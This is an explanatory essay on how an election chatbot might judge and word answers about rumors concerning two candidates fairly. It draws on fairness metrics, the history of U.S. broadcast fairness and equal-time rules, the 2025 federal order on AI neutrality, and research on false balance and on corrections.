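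*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto et al., 2021), a paper by Facebook researchers, proposes weighing how bad each error is. It argues that if a mistake is equally bad whichever group it affects, both groups should face the same cutoff. In its hypothetical example, a cancer affects 26% of women and 22% of men, and missing a case is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient. The best rule is to treat anyone with more than a 20% chance of having the cancer. This rule misses 22% of cases in women and 43% in men, but forcing those rates to match would leave at least one group worse off without helping the other.

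Suppose that denying a true rumor is four times as bad as leaving a false one uncorrected. The chatbot should then call a rumor false only if it is at least 80% likely to be false. Flagged rumors about both candidates meet that cutoff, since they are 98.8% likely to be false for one candidate and 90% for the other. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes the general point that a single cutoff holds everyone to the same standard but usually produces unequal error rates.

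But a single cutoff can also look unfair. If denying a true rumor were nineteen times as bad as failing to deny a false one, the chatbot should call a rumor false only when it is at least 95% likely to be false. It might then call a flagged rumor about A false but not a flagged rumor about B, although the flag is equally strong evidence in both cases. The verdicts would differ only because rumors about A are false more often, so the rule applies equal standards only if that base rate counts as evidence.

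These calculations assume the checker makes errors at the same rate for both candidates, but real systems may not. *Yesterday's News* (2024) found that misinformation detectors performed worse on publishers with more extreme politics. If a chatbot has the same weakness with candidates, some of the gap between A and B will come from its own bias, and a developer could not justify that part by citing base rates.

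### What silence shows when scrutiny is uneven

Many new rumors have been neither confirmed nor refuted. The lack of confirmation is stronger evidence against a rumor when it is more likely that someone would have found and published proof if the rumor were true.

Let p be the probability that a rumor is true before anyone investigates, and d the chance that someone would have confirmed it by now if it were true. Assume that nobody ever confirms a false rumor. If no confirmation has appeared, the probability that the rumor is true is:

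p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose 100 rumors circulate about each candidate and 20 in each group are true, so p is 0.2. Reporters follow A closely and confirm 18 of the 20 true rumors, so d is 0.9. Of the 82 unconfirmed rumors about A, two are true, or 2.4%. Hardly anyone covers B, and reporters confirm only six of the 20 true rumors, so d is 0.3. Of the 94 unconfirmed rumors about B, 14 are true, or 14.9%.

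An unconfirmed rumor about B is therefore about six times as likely to be true as one about A, even though both seemed equally plausible at first. A chatbot that calls every unconfirmed rumor false would wrongly deny 2 true rumors about A and 14 about B. It would apply the same rule to both candidates, but that rule doesn't account for how hard anyone has looked. A better answer about B would add that few reporters cover B, so the lack of confirmation is weaker evidence that the rumor is false.

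The philosopher Sanford Goldberg, writing in the Illinois Times, calls reasoning from silence the "no news shortcut". It works for the collapse of the Eiffel Tower, which everyone would hear about, but it is risky for local news, because so many outlets have closed that there is less coverage than many people assume. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, discuss Goldberg's conditions for relying on silence. A source must reliably cover the subject, it must have had enough time to report, and the person relying on the silence must be someone who would receive the report. A chatbot can fail the last condition if its search never reaches the local newspaper. A rumor that began this morning fails the time condition, so d is close to zero and the formula gives back roughly the original p.

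An opponent's silence about a rumor can be more informative than a newspaper's. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* argues that when a source wants people to believe a claim but has to be accurate, its silence suggests that it does not believe the claim. If B's campaign has a strong reason to accuse A of voting for the brother's firm and never does, the rumor is less likely to be true. The inference is weaker if the campaign has other reasons to keep quiet, such as a similar contract in B's own family.

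The formula also needs a starting value for p, and a story being a rumor does not justify setting it near zero. Coady (2006) argues in *Rumour Has It* that the usual arguments against believing rumors are extremely weak and that rumors can be a source of knowledge.

Uneven scrutiny can also make two candidates with the same base rate look different. In this example, reporters confirm 18 rumors about A and 6 about B, so anyone who treats "unconfirmed" as "false" will estimate base rates of 18% and 6% when both are 20%. Chouldechova describes the same problem with crime data, because researchers cannot observe offenses that the police never solve. In the FBI statistics that Chouldechova cites, the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, fairness tests that rely on recorded crime may be misleading.

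### May a candidate's record or party count as evidence?

In the original example, 90% of the rumors about A and 50% of the rumors about B are false. If a new rumor appears about each candidate and the evidence for both is equally good, should the chatbot give the two rumors different probabilities of being true?

The effect of the record is easier to see in odds. The odds that a rumor is false equal the odds before the evidence, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the rumor were false than if it were true. The starting odds are 9 to 1 for A and 1 to 1 for B. A flag from the imperfect checker multiplies both by nine, to 81 to 1 and 9 to 1, which match the "1 in 82" and "1 in 10" in the table. Minutes and a recording might multiply the odds by 1,000, which would make both rumors more than 99% likely to be false. The record therefore matters mainly when other evidence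 is weak. With no other evidence, a chatbot that used the record would call the rumor about A probably false and the one about B equally likely to be true or false.

The case for using the record is that a chatbot that ignores it will be poorly calibrated. Of the 120 rumors about A and B together, 100 are false. A chatbot that ignored which candidate a rumor was about would call any unchecked rumor 83% likely to be false, which is slightly too low for A and much too high for B. People also reason from records in everyday life, and a voter who has seen 90 stories about A turn out to be false has some reason to doubt the next one.

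Research on fact-checking software seems to support this argument. In *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (2017), Wang released 12,836 statements that PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale, along with each speaker's party and past ratings. In *Fake News Detection Through Multi-Perspective Speaker Profiles* (2017), Long, Lu and colleagues used these statements to train a model to predict the ratings. The model was right 24.5% of the time without information about the speaker and 36.8% of the time with the speaker's past ratings. *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* (2018) describes a later system that improved accuracy by 21% with a larger database of speakers' credibility, and that gave more weight to this credibility than to the statement itself.

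These gains may be partly an artifact. Wang warned that a speaker's past ratings include the rating of the statement the model is judging, so researchers have to subtract it. Long and colleagues do not describe doing so, and because speakers average fewer than four statements each, the effect could be large. In Wang's tests, adding the record lowered accuracy from 27.0% to 24.1%. These records also belong to the people who made the statements, so the closest equivalent for a rumor is the record of whoever started it. The 90 false stories about A may mostly be evidence about A's enemies.

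Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, left out speakers' records even though earlier research had found them useful. They point out that PolitiFact does not choose statements at random, so a politician may have a poor record because PolitiFact checked the controversial claims and skipped many ordinary true ones. A model could learn that pattern and then fail outside the dataset. They also mention ethical problems and the difficulty of judging speakers who have no record.

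Candidates could also manipulate a rule based on records. If A's supporters invented 100 absurd rumors about A, the share of false rumors would rise from 90% to 95%, and the starting odds against the next rumor would rise from 9:1 to 19:1. A true story about A would then need about twice as much evidence to be believed. Errors could also accumulate. If the chatbot denied true rumors because of A's record, and its denials were added to that record, the case against the next true rumor would look even stronger.

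The chatbot can use much of the useful information in a record without relying on the candidate's name. Suppose most of the false rumors about A came from three anonymous accounts. That is a good reason to doubt those accounts' next post, whether it is about A or B, but not to doubt a court filing about A. Similar past conduct can also be relevant. If B had failed to pay property tax before, a new tax rumor about B would be somewhat more plausible. In both cases the chatbot would be using a specific fact that bears on the claim, which it could share with the voter.

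The argument for using party is much weaker. In Long and colleagues' tests, adding the speaker's party to the text raised accuracy only from 24.5% to 24.6%, and in Wang's it lowered accuracy from 27.0% to 24.8%. Party membership might be more informative about rumors than about politicians' statements, but that would need separate evidence. Using it would also mean judging a candidate partly by stories about other people in the same party, which a voter could reasonably call partisan.

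Models may use party as a cue even if nobody intends it. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) asked three models questions that assumed false claims about German parties' positions. For example, one question asked whether voters resented the far-right AfD's opposition to permanent border controls, which the party in fact supports. A companion study, *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), found that the choice of parties clearly affected how well OpenAI's GPT rejected false premises. It did best when the AfD was one of the parties involved, and worse when the parties were politically close. This might be a political bias, but the AfD's positions may also be distinctive enough to make false descriptions easier to spot.

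## What happened when governments required balance?

From 1949 to 1987, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, required broadcasters to cover public controversies and air opposing views, a policy that became known as the fairness doctrine. A separate law on candidates' airtime is still in force. Since 2025, the federal government has also required the language models it buys to be truthful and neutral.

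### The two duties of the fairness doctrine

The founding document is the FCC's *Editorializing by Broadcast Licensees*, which the agency adopted in June 1949 after hearing 49 witnesses. Stations had understood an earlier ruling to forbid them from taking sides on the air. The report allowed them to do so if they devoted a reasonable share of their time to public issues and gave listeners a reasonable opportunity to hear the opposing positions of responsible groups.

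A station had to seek out opponents rather than wait for them to ask for time, but they could not block a program by refusing to appear. The station chose the topics, formats and speakers, and the FCC reviewed its whole record to judge whether it had made a reasonable effort. The report gives the example of a station that lets only supporters of a bill in Congress speak. The FCC could find that station at fault without deciding whether the bill was good.

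One commissioner, E. M. Webster, voted for the report but complained that it left station owners in a "quandary" because they would have to interpret an "involved academic legal treatise" to find out what they could do.

### Equal time for candidates

The equal-time rule is older, and Congress wrote it into Section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934. Covington's *FCC Issues Guidance Focused on Candidate Appearances on Talk Shows* (2026) explains that a station that gives one legally qualified candidate free airtime usually has to offer comparable time to the others running for the same office. This is a form of equal outcomes, since the rule is based on airtime, regardless of what the candidates say.

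Only a candidate's own appearance triggers Section 315. In the invented race for mayor, a station could spend an evening discussing the paving contract without having to give any candidate time. But if A came to the studio to answer the rumor, B could claim the same amount of time.

Stations may not remove false statements from a candidate's broadcast. The broadcasters' trade association, NAB (1948), reported that a station in Port Huron had refused to air a city commission candidate's script because it contained allegedly libelous material, and had then refused to carry any broadcasts in that campaign. The FCC called this censorship and said Congress had given stations no such power over candidates. In 1959 the Supreme Court held in *Farmers Union v. WDAY* that, because stations could not censor candidates, people could not sue a station for libel over a candidate's words.

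The equal-time rule also caused trouble for news programs. Earlier in 1959, the FCC ruled that Chicago stations owed time to Lar Daly, a perennial candidate, because their newscasts had shown his opponents. Congress soon exempted genuine newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries and coverage of news events. In 1960 it also suspended the rule for the presidential race, so the networks could broadcast the Kennedy–Nixon debates without offering time to every minor candidate.

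### An attack on one man reaches the Supreme Court

In November 1964, radio station WGCB in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, aired a fifteen-minute talk by Billy James Hargis, a conservative preacher. Hargis attacked Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a critical book about Barry Goldwater, the Republican who had just lost the presidential election. Hargis said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges against city officials, that Cook had then worked for a publication with Communist ties, and that the book was meant to smear Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC ordered the station to send Cook a transcript and give him the time, and the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969).

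While the case was in the courts, the FCC wrote the right of reply into a regulation, the personal attack rule of 1967. It applied when someone attacked the honesty, character or integrity of an identified person or group during a discussion of a controversial public issue. The station had to notify the target, supply a script, tape or summary of the attack, and offer a reasonable opportunity to respond, all within a week of the attack. A companion rule covered editorials for or against candidates. The U.S. Supreme Court described both rules as parts of the fairness doctrine and distinct from Section 315.

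The personal attack rule was closer to equal standards than to equal outcomes. If a station aired twenty separate attacks on A's honesty and five on B's, it could owe A twenty replies and B five. But the FCC exempted newscasts and attacks that candidates and their campaigns made on each other, so the rule did not cover many of the rumors that matter most in an election.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rules without dissent. It reasoned that far more people wanted to broadcast than the airwaves could carry, so the government had to license a few and turn the rest away. A license holder therefore had no constitutional right to monopolize a frequency, and the government could require that person to share it. The Court held that the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of broadcasters. It also rejected the claim that better technology had ended the scarcity of frequencies, noting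 that new uses for the spectrum had kept pace with the improvements.

Broadcasters warned that the rules would lead stations to avoid controversy. The justices considered this speculative and said the FCC could insist on coverage. They said they could reconsider if the rules turned out to reduce the amount of discussion.

The scarcity argument did not extend to print. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida legislature, relied on a state law that entitled candidates to reply to newspaper attacks. Tornillo's side argued that a handful of owners had come to dominate the press. The Court unanimously struck down the law anyway, partly because editors who had to print replies might decide it was safer to avoid controversy.

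*Red Lion* also has a partisan history. In *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976), Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported that the Democratic Party had helped pay for Cook's book and had encouraged fairness complaints to make right-wing broadcasts more expensive. Cook may still have deserved a chance to reply, but a rule that anyone with a grievance could use was also useful to a party that could organize many complaints.

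### What did stations owe to the truth?

The FCC's written policy put accuracy first. The commission said in 1949 that stations were free to give their opinions but not to distort or suppress the basic facts of a controversy, and that no discussion could be fair in a "climate of false or misleading information". The paving example separates facts from values in a similar way.

The FCC had promised not to judge the merits of the issues, so in a personal attack case it asked whether the target had received a chance to respond. At the oral argument in *Red Lion*, the station's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the FCC and the lower court had both considered it immaterial whether the Hargis broadcast was true. Cook would have had the same right to answer a true accusation as a false one.

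A station that aired the rumor about A's vote could therefore have complied by letting A deny it, without checking the council's minutes. Its listeners would have learned about as much as a voter does from a chatbot that calls the rumor disputed.

The FCC came closest to judging facts when it dealt with smoking. In 1967 it ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertisements had to devote significant time to the health case against smoking. After Congress banned the advertisements from the air, a tobacco company sought time to answer the anti-smoking messages. The FCC decided that stations could reasonably treat the danger of smoking as no longer controversial, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in *Larus & Brother Co. v. FCC* (1971). Stations therefore had to provide balance only while the question was reasonably open. But the court ruled seven years after the Surgeon General's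 report on smoking, and a rumor in the last month of a campaign has to be judged in days.

### Did the doctrine silence broadcasters?

In 1985 the FCC concluded that the fairness doctrine had reduced coverage of controversial issues, contrary to its purpose. A station that aired a contentious program risked drawing a complaint, paying legal fees, giving opponents free airtime and, in the worst case, losing its license. Avoiding the subject carried very little risk, because the FCC hardly ever enforced the duty to cover public issues. In a rare exception, the FCC found in 1976 that a West Virginia station had failed to cover strip mining, a major local issue.

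The case that ended the doctrine concerned a television station in Syracuse, New York, that ran advertisements promoting a nuclear power plant. An anti-nuclear group, the Syracuse Peace Council, complained that the station had not aired the other side, and in 1984 the FCC agreed. The station's owner challenged the doctrine as unconstitutional, and an appeals court told the FCC to consider that argument. Congress passed a bill in 1987 to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed it. That August the FCC ruled for the station and stopped enforcing the doctrine. The appeals court upheld the decision in 1989 without deciding whether the doctrine was constitutional.

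The rules on personal attacks and political editorials lasted until October 2000, when the same court ordered the FCC to repeal them because the agency had failed to justify keeping them.

Much of the evidence for the FCC's 1985 finding of a chilling effect came from broadcasters describing their own decisions. They knew why they had dropped a program, but most of them also wanted the doctrine gone. The FCC had considered the same complaint in its 1974 *Fairness Report* and found no good evidence for it.

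After the repeal, the share of AM stations specializing in news, talk or public affairs rose from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995, according to Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa's *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997). The FCC had predicted a change in this direction, but music was also moving to FM in those years, which left AM stations in need of other programming, and satellites made national talk shows cheap to distribute. The study measured the amount of informational programming rather than its balance or accuracy, so listeners could have had far more political talk to choose from and still have heard only one side.

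Defenders of the doctrine note that the FCC dismissed the great majority of fairness complaints. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a station might avoid a subject to save the cost of answering a complaint it would have won. Overall, the evidence makes some chilling effect likely but does not reliably show how large it was.

### The return of equal time

The equal-time rule attracted little attention for years, partly because the FCC interpreted the news exemptions generously. It classified the ABC talk show *The View* as a bona fide news program in 2002, according to *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'* (Noveck, 2026). In 2006 it reached a similar conclusion about the interview portions of *The Tonight Show*, and broadcasters relied on that ruling for nearly two decades, according to the law firm Elias Law Group.

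Terry and Ugland (2026), in *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule*, describe how this changed under Brendan Carr, President Trump's choice to lead the FCC. In September 2025, Carr suggested that *The View* might be breaking the rule. On January 21, 2026, the agency announced that it would no longer presume that late-night and daytime talk shows qualified for the news interview exemption, and Carr soon acknowledged a formal investigation of *The View*. The notice, quoted in Media Action Center's *FCC Guidance on Bonafide News* (2026), also says that a program "motivated by partisan purposes" cannot claim an exemption. That test depends on a producer's motives, which are harder to measure than airtime.

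The Washington Examiner's *FCC warns late-night and daytime talk shows about political equal-time exemptions* cites a count that supporters of the change can use. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, found that late-night shows had hosted 31 Democrats and no Republican elected officials. The gap is too large to dismiss, but like the counts of flagged posts, it doesn't show the cause. It would be the same whether the shows refused to invite Republicans or Republicans declined to come. The rule also doesn't apply to elected officials who aren't running for office.

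In September 2026 the FCC warned ABC about Jimmy Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate from Texas. Kimmel put the interview on YouTube instead of television. Baertlein (2026), in *Republican senator's TV interview passes muster with FCC's Carr*, reports that two days later Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from the same state, appeared on ESPN, and that the FCC's Carr saw no violation. Carr said that the rule does not cover cable channels and that Cruz was not a candidate that year. Both reasons would apply equally to a Democrat, so the different outcomes are poor evidence of bias. A better test would be a Republican candidate's interview on a broadcast talk show.

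The evidence of bias is stronger in how the FCC used its other powers. It ordered early reviews of ABC's station licenses, which a federal judge, Loren AliKhan, blocked on November 25, 2026. According to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026), AliKhan found that the reviews were retaliation for speech the administration disliked, and counted eleven calls by Trump over two years for the FCC to take away ABC's licenses. The FCC says it began the reviews because of concerns about discrimination in Disney's diversity programs. The ruling is a preliminary injunction on the license reviews, so it leaves the new reading of the equal-time rule in place.

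These events also provide new evidence on the chilling effect. Tani (2026) reported in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* that the show had booked fewer candidates since February, and by the fall it had stopped hosting them, according to NPR. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, said in a statement that the Talarico interview was the second in a matter of months that a late-night host had disclosed withholding (Talkers, *FCC’s Gomez Comments on Kimmel’s Spiked Talarico Interview*, 2026).

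ABC was trying to win a lawsuit, which gave it a reason to stress the damage, but anyone can check a show's guest list. It is harder to say how much of the change came from the equal-time rule itself. NBC complied with the rule in 2024 by giving Trump time after Kamala Harris appeared on *Saturday Night Live*. ABC could have made a similar offer to Talarico's opponents, but it was also facing a threat to its licenses.

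### A federal order that asks for truth and neutrality

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order on the language models that federal agencies buy. It argues that ideological biases can distort a model's output, and names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as one of the most destructive examples. The order says the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" sold privately, as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

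The budget office's instructions to agencies followed in December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, sets out the order's two requirements:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".
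- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan tools, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in their outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

Neither requirement mentions equal outcomes. A model that corrected ninety false rumors about candidate A and ten about candidate B would meet the first if its verdicts were right. It would also meet the second, because the imbalance would come from the rumors and not from a judgment the developer built in. The clause on uncertainty comes close to requiring calibration.

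Compliance is hard to prove. Agencies must ask sellers for basic documents, such as the acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and for a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, and the memorandum's example is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". Some developers already run such tests. If one prompt is about a false rumor concerning A and the other is about a true one concerning B, an accurate model should give different answers, but a tester who expected matching answers would record bias. The memorandum includes no method for choosing the pairs, no passing score and no ranking of the two principles, though it notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

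Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. New contracts must include the requirements, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable. An agency can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too. It expires on December 11, 2027, unless the budget director decides otherwise.

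Critics have raised two objections to the policy. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal institute, predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable, since companies could lose contracts for not matching an agency's definitions of truth and neutrality. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, considers the guidance too weak because it lets sellers evaluate their own models and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. Both could be right, because vague terms and self-reported tests may leave most models unexamined while still giving an official who dislikes an answer grounds to complain.

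### Which lessons carry over to chatbots?

The legal basis of *Red Lion* mostly does not apply to chatbots. A chatbot uses no scarce frequency and needs no license, so if courts treat its answers as the company's speech, it is more like the *Miami Herald* than WGCB. In 1974 the Court rejected an argument about newspaper owners similar to one that could be made about AI, that only a few companies can afford to build the best models. The 2025 order avoids much of this problem by relying on the government's choices as a customer.

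The practice of judging a station by its whole record doesn't carry over to chatbots either. A station could be fair without balancing every program, because a listener might hear one side of an argument on Monday and the other on Thursday. But a voter may ask a chatbot only one question, about candidate A. If the answer is misleading, giving somebody else an equally misleading answer about candidate B does not correct it.

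The right of reply transfers better to chatbots. A reply on the radio took time away from other programs, but a chatbot can report A's response in one sentence, next to what the minutes show. It can do this for every candidate who faces an accusation, even if one candidate gets more replies than another. The reply should not determine the verdict, though, because candidates can deny true stories too.

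A company that gets complaints about its chatbot's answers but none about its refusals has the same incentive to stay silent that a station manager had in 1985. Refusing is even easier for a chatbot, which has no airtime to fill. The FCC's requirement that stations cover public issues was a sensible remedy, but the agency rarely enforced it. A comparable rule for chatbots would count a refusal to answer a checkable question as a failure, even when the chatbot refuses equally for both candidates.

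Both parties have used broadcasting rules for their own purposes, as Friendly's account of the 1960s and the dispute over ABC's licenses show. A standard that depends on motive, such as "partisan purposes" or an intention to encode ideology, gives its enforcers wide discretion. The name-swap test gives them less, because people from both parties can repeat it.

The largest difference is who has to judge the facts. A station could meet its obligations by putting A and an accuser on the air and letting listeners decide between them, but a chatbot that answers a voter's question about the paving contract has to weigh the evidence itself.

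## What do readers believe after a balanced answer or a one-sided correction?

Airing both sides of a dispute, as the fairness doctrine required, informs people only if they draw sound conclusions from what they hear. Much of the research on this began with news about climate change, where reporters kept quoting both sides after most scientists agreed.

### False balance in newspapers

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, sampled 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that dealt with causes, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it. Another 35% mentioned both views but gave more weight to the human contribution, which was closest to the scientific consensus. In 1988 and 1989, most coverage followed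 the scientists. Balanced articles became the most common kind from 1990, as the issue grew more political and a small group of skeptics began to appear in the news.

Boykoff and Boykoff cite earlier research that describes balance as a substitute for checking claims, since reporters often lack the time or expertise to test them. Similarly, a chatbot that doesn't find the council's minutes in its search can call the paving rumor disputed without checking it.

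The study also counted 367 articles about what governments should do, and 78% of them gave equal attention to options ranging from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. Boykoff and Boykoff called this biased too, because scientific bodies had urged mandatory action. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that coverage of the science was falsely balanced, but objects that the paper confuses what the science says with what ought to be done. This objection is sound because people who agree about the causes of warming can still disagree about mandatory limits, so only the 53% figure is good evidence of false balance.

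That figure is also out of date. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, note that other researchers still cite the 2004 paper as evidence of a continuing problem. They coded 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers from five English-speaking countries. Of the 2,662 that took some position on the causes of climate change, 90% were accurate and about 6% (150) were falsely balanced. The newer sample includes letters and editorials, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that newspapers can give up false balance on a question of fact.

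In *Climate Journalism is Broken*, Pielke argues that the "balance as bias" thesis drove differences of opinion out of climate reporting and let advocacy spread. A developer could repeat that mistake by training a chatbot so firmly against false balance that it declares rumors true or false before anyone has settled them.

### What two opposing comments do to readers

Counting articles does not show what readers came to believe. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested what readers believe using real opinions from a panel of economists. Each participant saw one statement and a table with the percentage of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The economists largely agreed on two of the four statements. For example, 93% thought a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for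 cars, and 2% disagreed. They were divided on the other two, including one about the minimum wage.

Some participants saw only the table. Others also read one comment from an economist on each side, and the instructions explained how the comments had been chosen. On the statements with strong agreement, people who read the comments perceived less agreement, even though the table already showed how far the panel agreed. They were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments had little effect on the divided statements.

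The effects were modest. In a similar experiment with film reviews, participants who saw only the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews estimated the overall scores of well-reviewed films at 90.0 out of 100. Those who also read the best and worst reviews estimated 88.4. The gap grew to almost five points in a version where participants had to rate each excerpt first, so the distortion may depend on how much attention readers give the opposing comments. In a short chatbot answer made up mostly of two opposing accounts, readers would give those accounts nearly all their attention.

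Koehler chose unnamed films and technical economic questions partly to avoid strong prior opinions, and notes that people with such opinions may find it easier to dismiss a dissenting expert. The participants also judged what experts thought, whereas a rumor about a candidate seldom has a panel of experts. But the disputed answer about A is in one respect worse than anything in these experiments, because it doesn't indicate where the evidence lies.

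Imundo (2021) found a similar effect in three experiments on climate change, a politically charged subject. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the consensus view appeared beside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Reading a statement about the weight of the evidence afterwards reduced the weight participants gave to people who deny climate change, according to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*.

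A chatbot could use the same remedy by reporting that A's critics reject A's account and then stating what the minutes and the recording show. Koehler's results suggest that this would not completely remove the distortion, since it persisted even when participants had the exact percentages in front of them.

### Can an answer spread the rumor it mentions?

The balancing answer about the paving contract mentions B's unpaid taxes without saying whether the story is true. Research on innuendo suggests that this can do harm. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, proposed that people who hear a leading question assume the questioner had some basis for asking it, and so treat the question itself as evidence. The reply can mislead listeners further, because people tend to cooperate with a questioner and answer within the question's terms.

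Indiana University Media School's *Why are journalists spreading rumors?* gives an example from 1989. Shortly before Jim Wright announced his resignation as Speaker of the House, a television anchorman asked a correspondent whether Tom Foley, Wright's likely successor, had a "problem". The commentator thought the question was enough to create one. A voter may likewise assume that a chatbot had a reason to bring up B's taxes. But the 1982 theory is about conversation between people, and readers may assume less about a machine.

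The evidence answer also repeats a rumor to deny it. This could be a problem because people tend to find a statement more believable when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the truth effect. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) review attempts to prevent it. Warning people about the effect reduced but did not eliminate it. Asking them to focus on accuracy eliminated it only for statements they already knew something about. Few voters know anything about a local paving contract, so asking them to focus on accuracy would help least with the rumors that are hardest to check.

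In 2005 Ian Skurnik and colleagues reported that repeatedly telling older adults a claim was false made them more likely to remember it as true three days later. Findings like this led to advice that a correction should avoid repeating the false claim. Later attempts to find such a "familiarity backfire effect" have mostly failed. In 2020 Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick published three experiments, with 1,718 participants in total, on false claims that were new to the readers. A week later, those who had read a correction generally believed the claims no more than people who had seen neither the claims nor the corrections. A clear denial that A voted for the contract is therefore unlikely to spread the story, even among voters who had not heard it. These results don't apply to the story about B's taxes, because it comes with no denial.

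Repetition can also work against a rumor. A 2020 experiment found that repeating a statement made people more likely to judge that it had been used as fake news. An outside researcher later discovered programming errors that could have produced the result, so Béna, Corneille and colleagues fixed the errors, ran two large replications, and found the effect on fake-news judgments again. People may notice that a claim is familiar and then interpret that familiarity according to the question they are asked.

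How a chatbot words a denial probably matters more than whether it repeats the rumor. Nyhan and Reifler (2021) showed people a series of news dispatches that hinted at misconduct by Don Swensen, a fictional Alaska state senator. A different explanation of events reduced the effect of the innuendo more than a denial did, even when strong evidence backed the denial. Telling a voter that A left the room before the vote gives them something to believe in place of the rumor. If the council's records show why the brother's firm won, for instance that it made the lowest bid, that would be worth including too.

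### How much does it cost to seem partisan?

All of this favors a direct correction if readers trust its source. A chatbot that keeps correcting rumors about A may look like A's ally, and B's supporters may then stop listening.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) measured the effect of that suspicion. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one such belief with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over three rounds. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without deceiving anyone.

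Before the conversation, they randomly assigned people to one of four groups:

- The control group saw a blank waiting screen.
- A second group read that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, with no mention of a direction.
- A third group read a "light" warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party's views.
- A fourth group read a "heavy" warning, which added facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans learned of Altman's donations to Democrats and saw a photograph of Altman with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned of a $1 million gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw Altman with Trump.

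On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 after the light warning and 0.86 after the heavy one. The heavy warning reduced the correction's effect by 28% (margin of error 16% to 40%). Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34.4% of the control group gave it up completely, compared with 22.1% after the heavy warning. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general warning did, so the suggestion that the model favored the other side is what weakened the correction.

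People who read the heavy warning wrote more and argued more, but they also reported less trust in AI chatbots and less willingness to use one again to challenge their opinions. The effect did not differ significantly between the parties, although the study was too small to rule out a difference.

The experiment allows a rough comparison of the two risks. People who saw the heavy warning still changed their beliefs 72% as much as the control group. To leave suspicious readers better informed, a balanced answer that everyone trusted would need more than 72% of the effect of a direct correction. No participants received a balanced answer, so its actual effect is unknown, but an answer that only calls a rumor disputed seems unlikely to reach 72%.

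A direct answer loses some of its advantage if distrustful readers stop using the chatbot. Suppose a balanced answer achieves 30% of the correction and keeps every reader, while a direct one achieves 72% with each distrustful reader who stays. The direct answer still corrects more in total unless over 58% of these readers leave. In the experiment, the heavy warning lowered willingness to use AI again by a fifth of a standard deviation, which does not suggest that large numbers would leave. However, this was after a single conversation, and the effect could differ over a campaign that lasts for months.

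Rumors may also be harder to correct than economic misconceptions. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose topics on which economists broadly agree, none of which required anyone to think better of a politician they disliked. They expect similar effects on other political subjects but did not test them. The warnings also came from the researchers. In a campaign, they would come from a party that readers already support, and that party could cite a lopsided total of corrections as evidence. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which people received information about a health care law. Stirring up party loyalties first and using uncivil language reduced the information's persuasive effect from six percentage points to three.

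### Neutrality as equal approval

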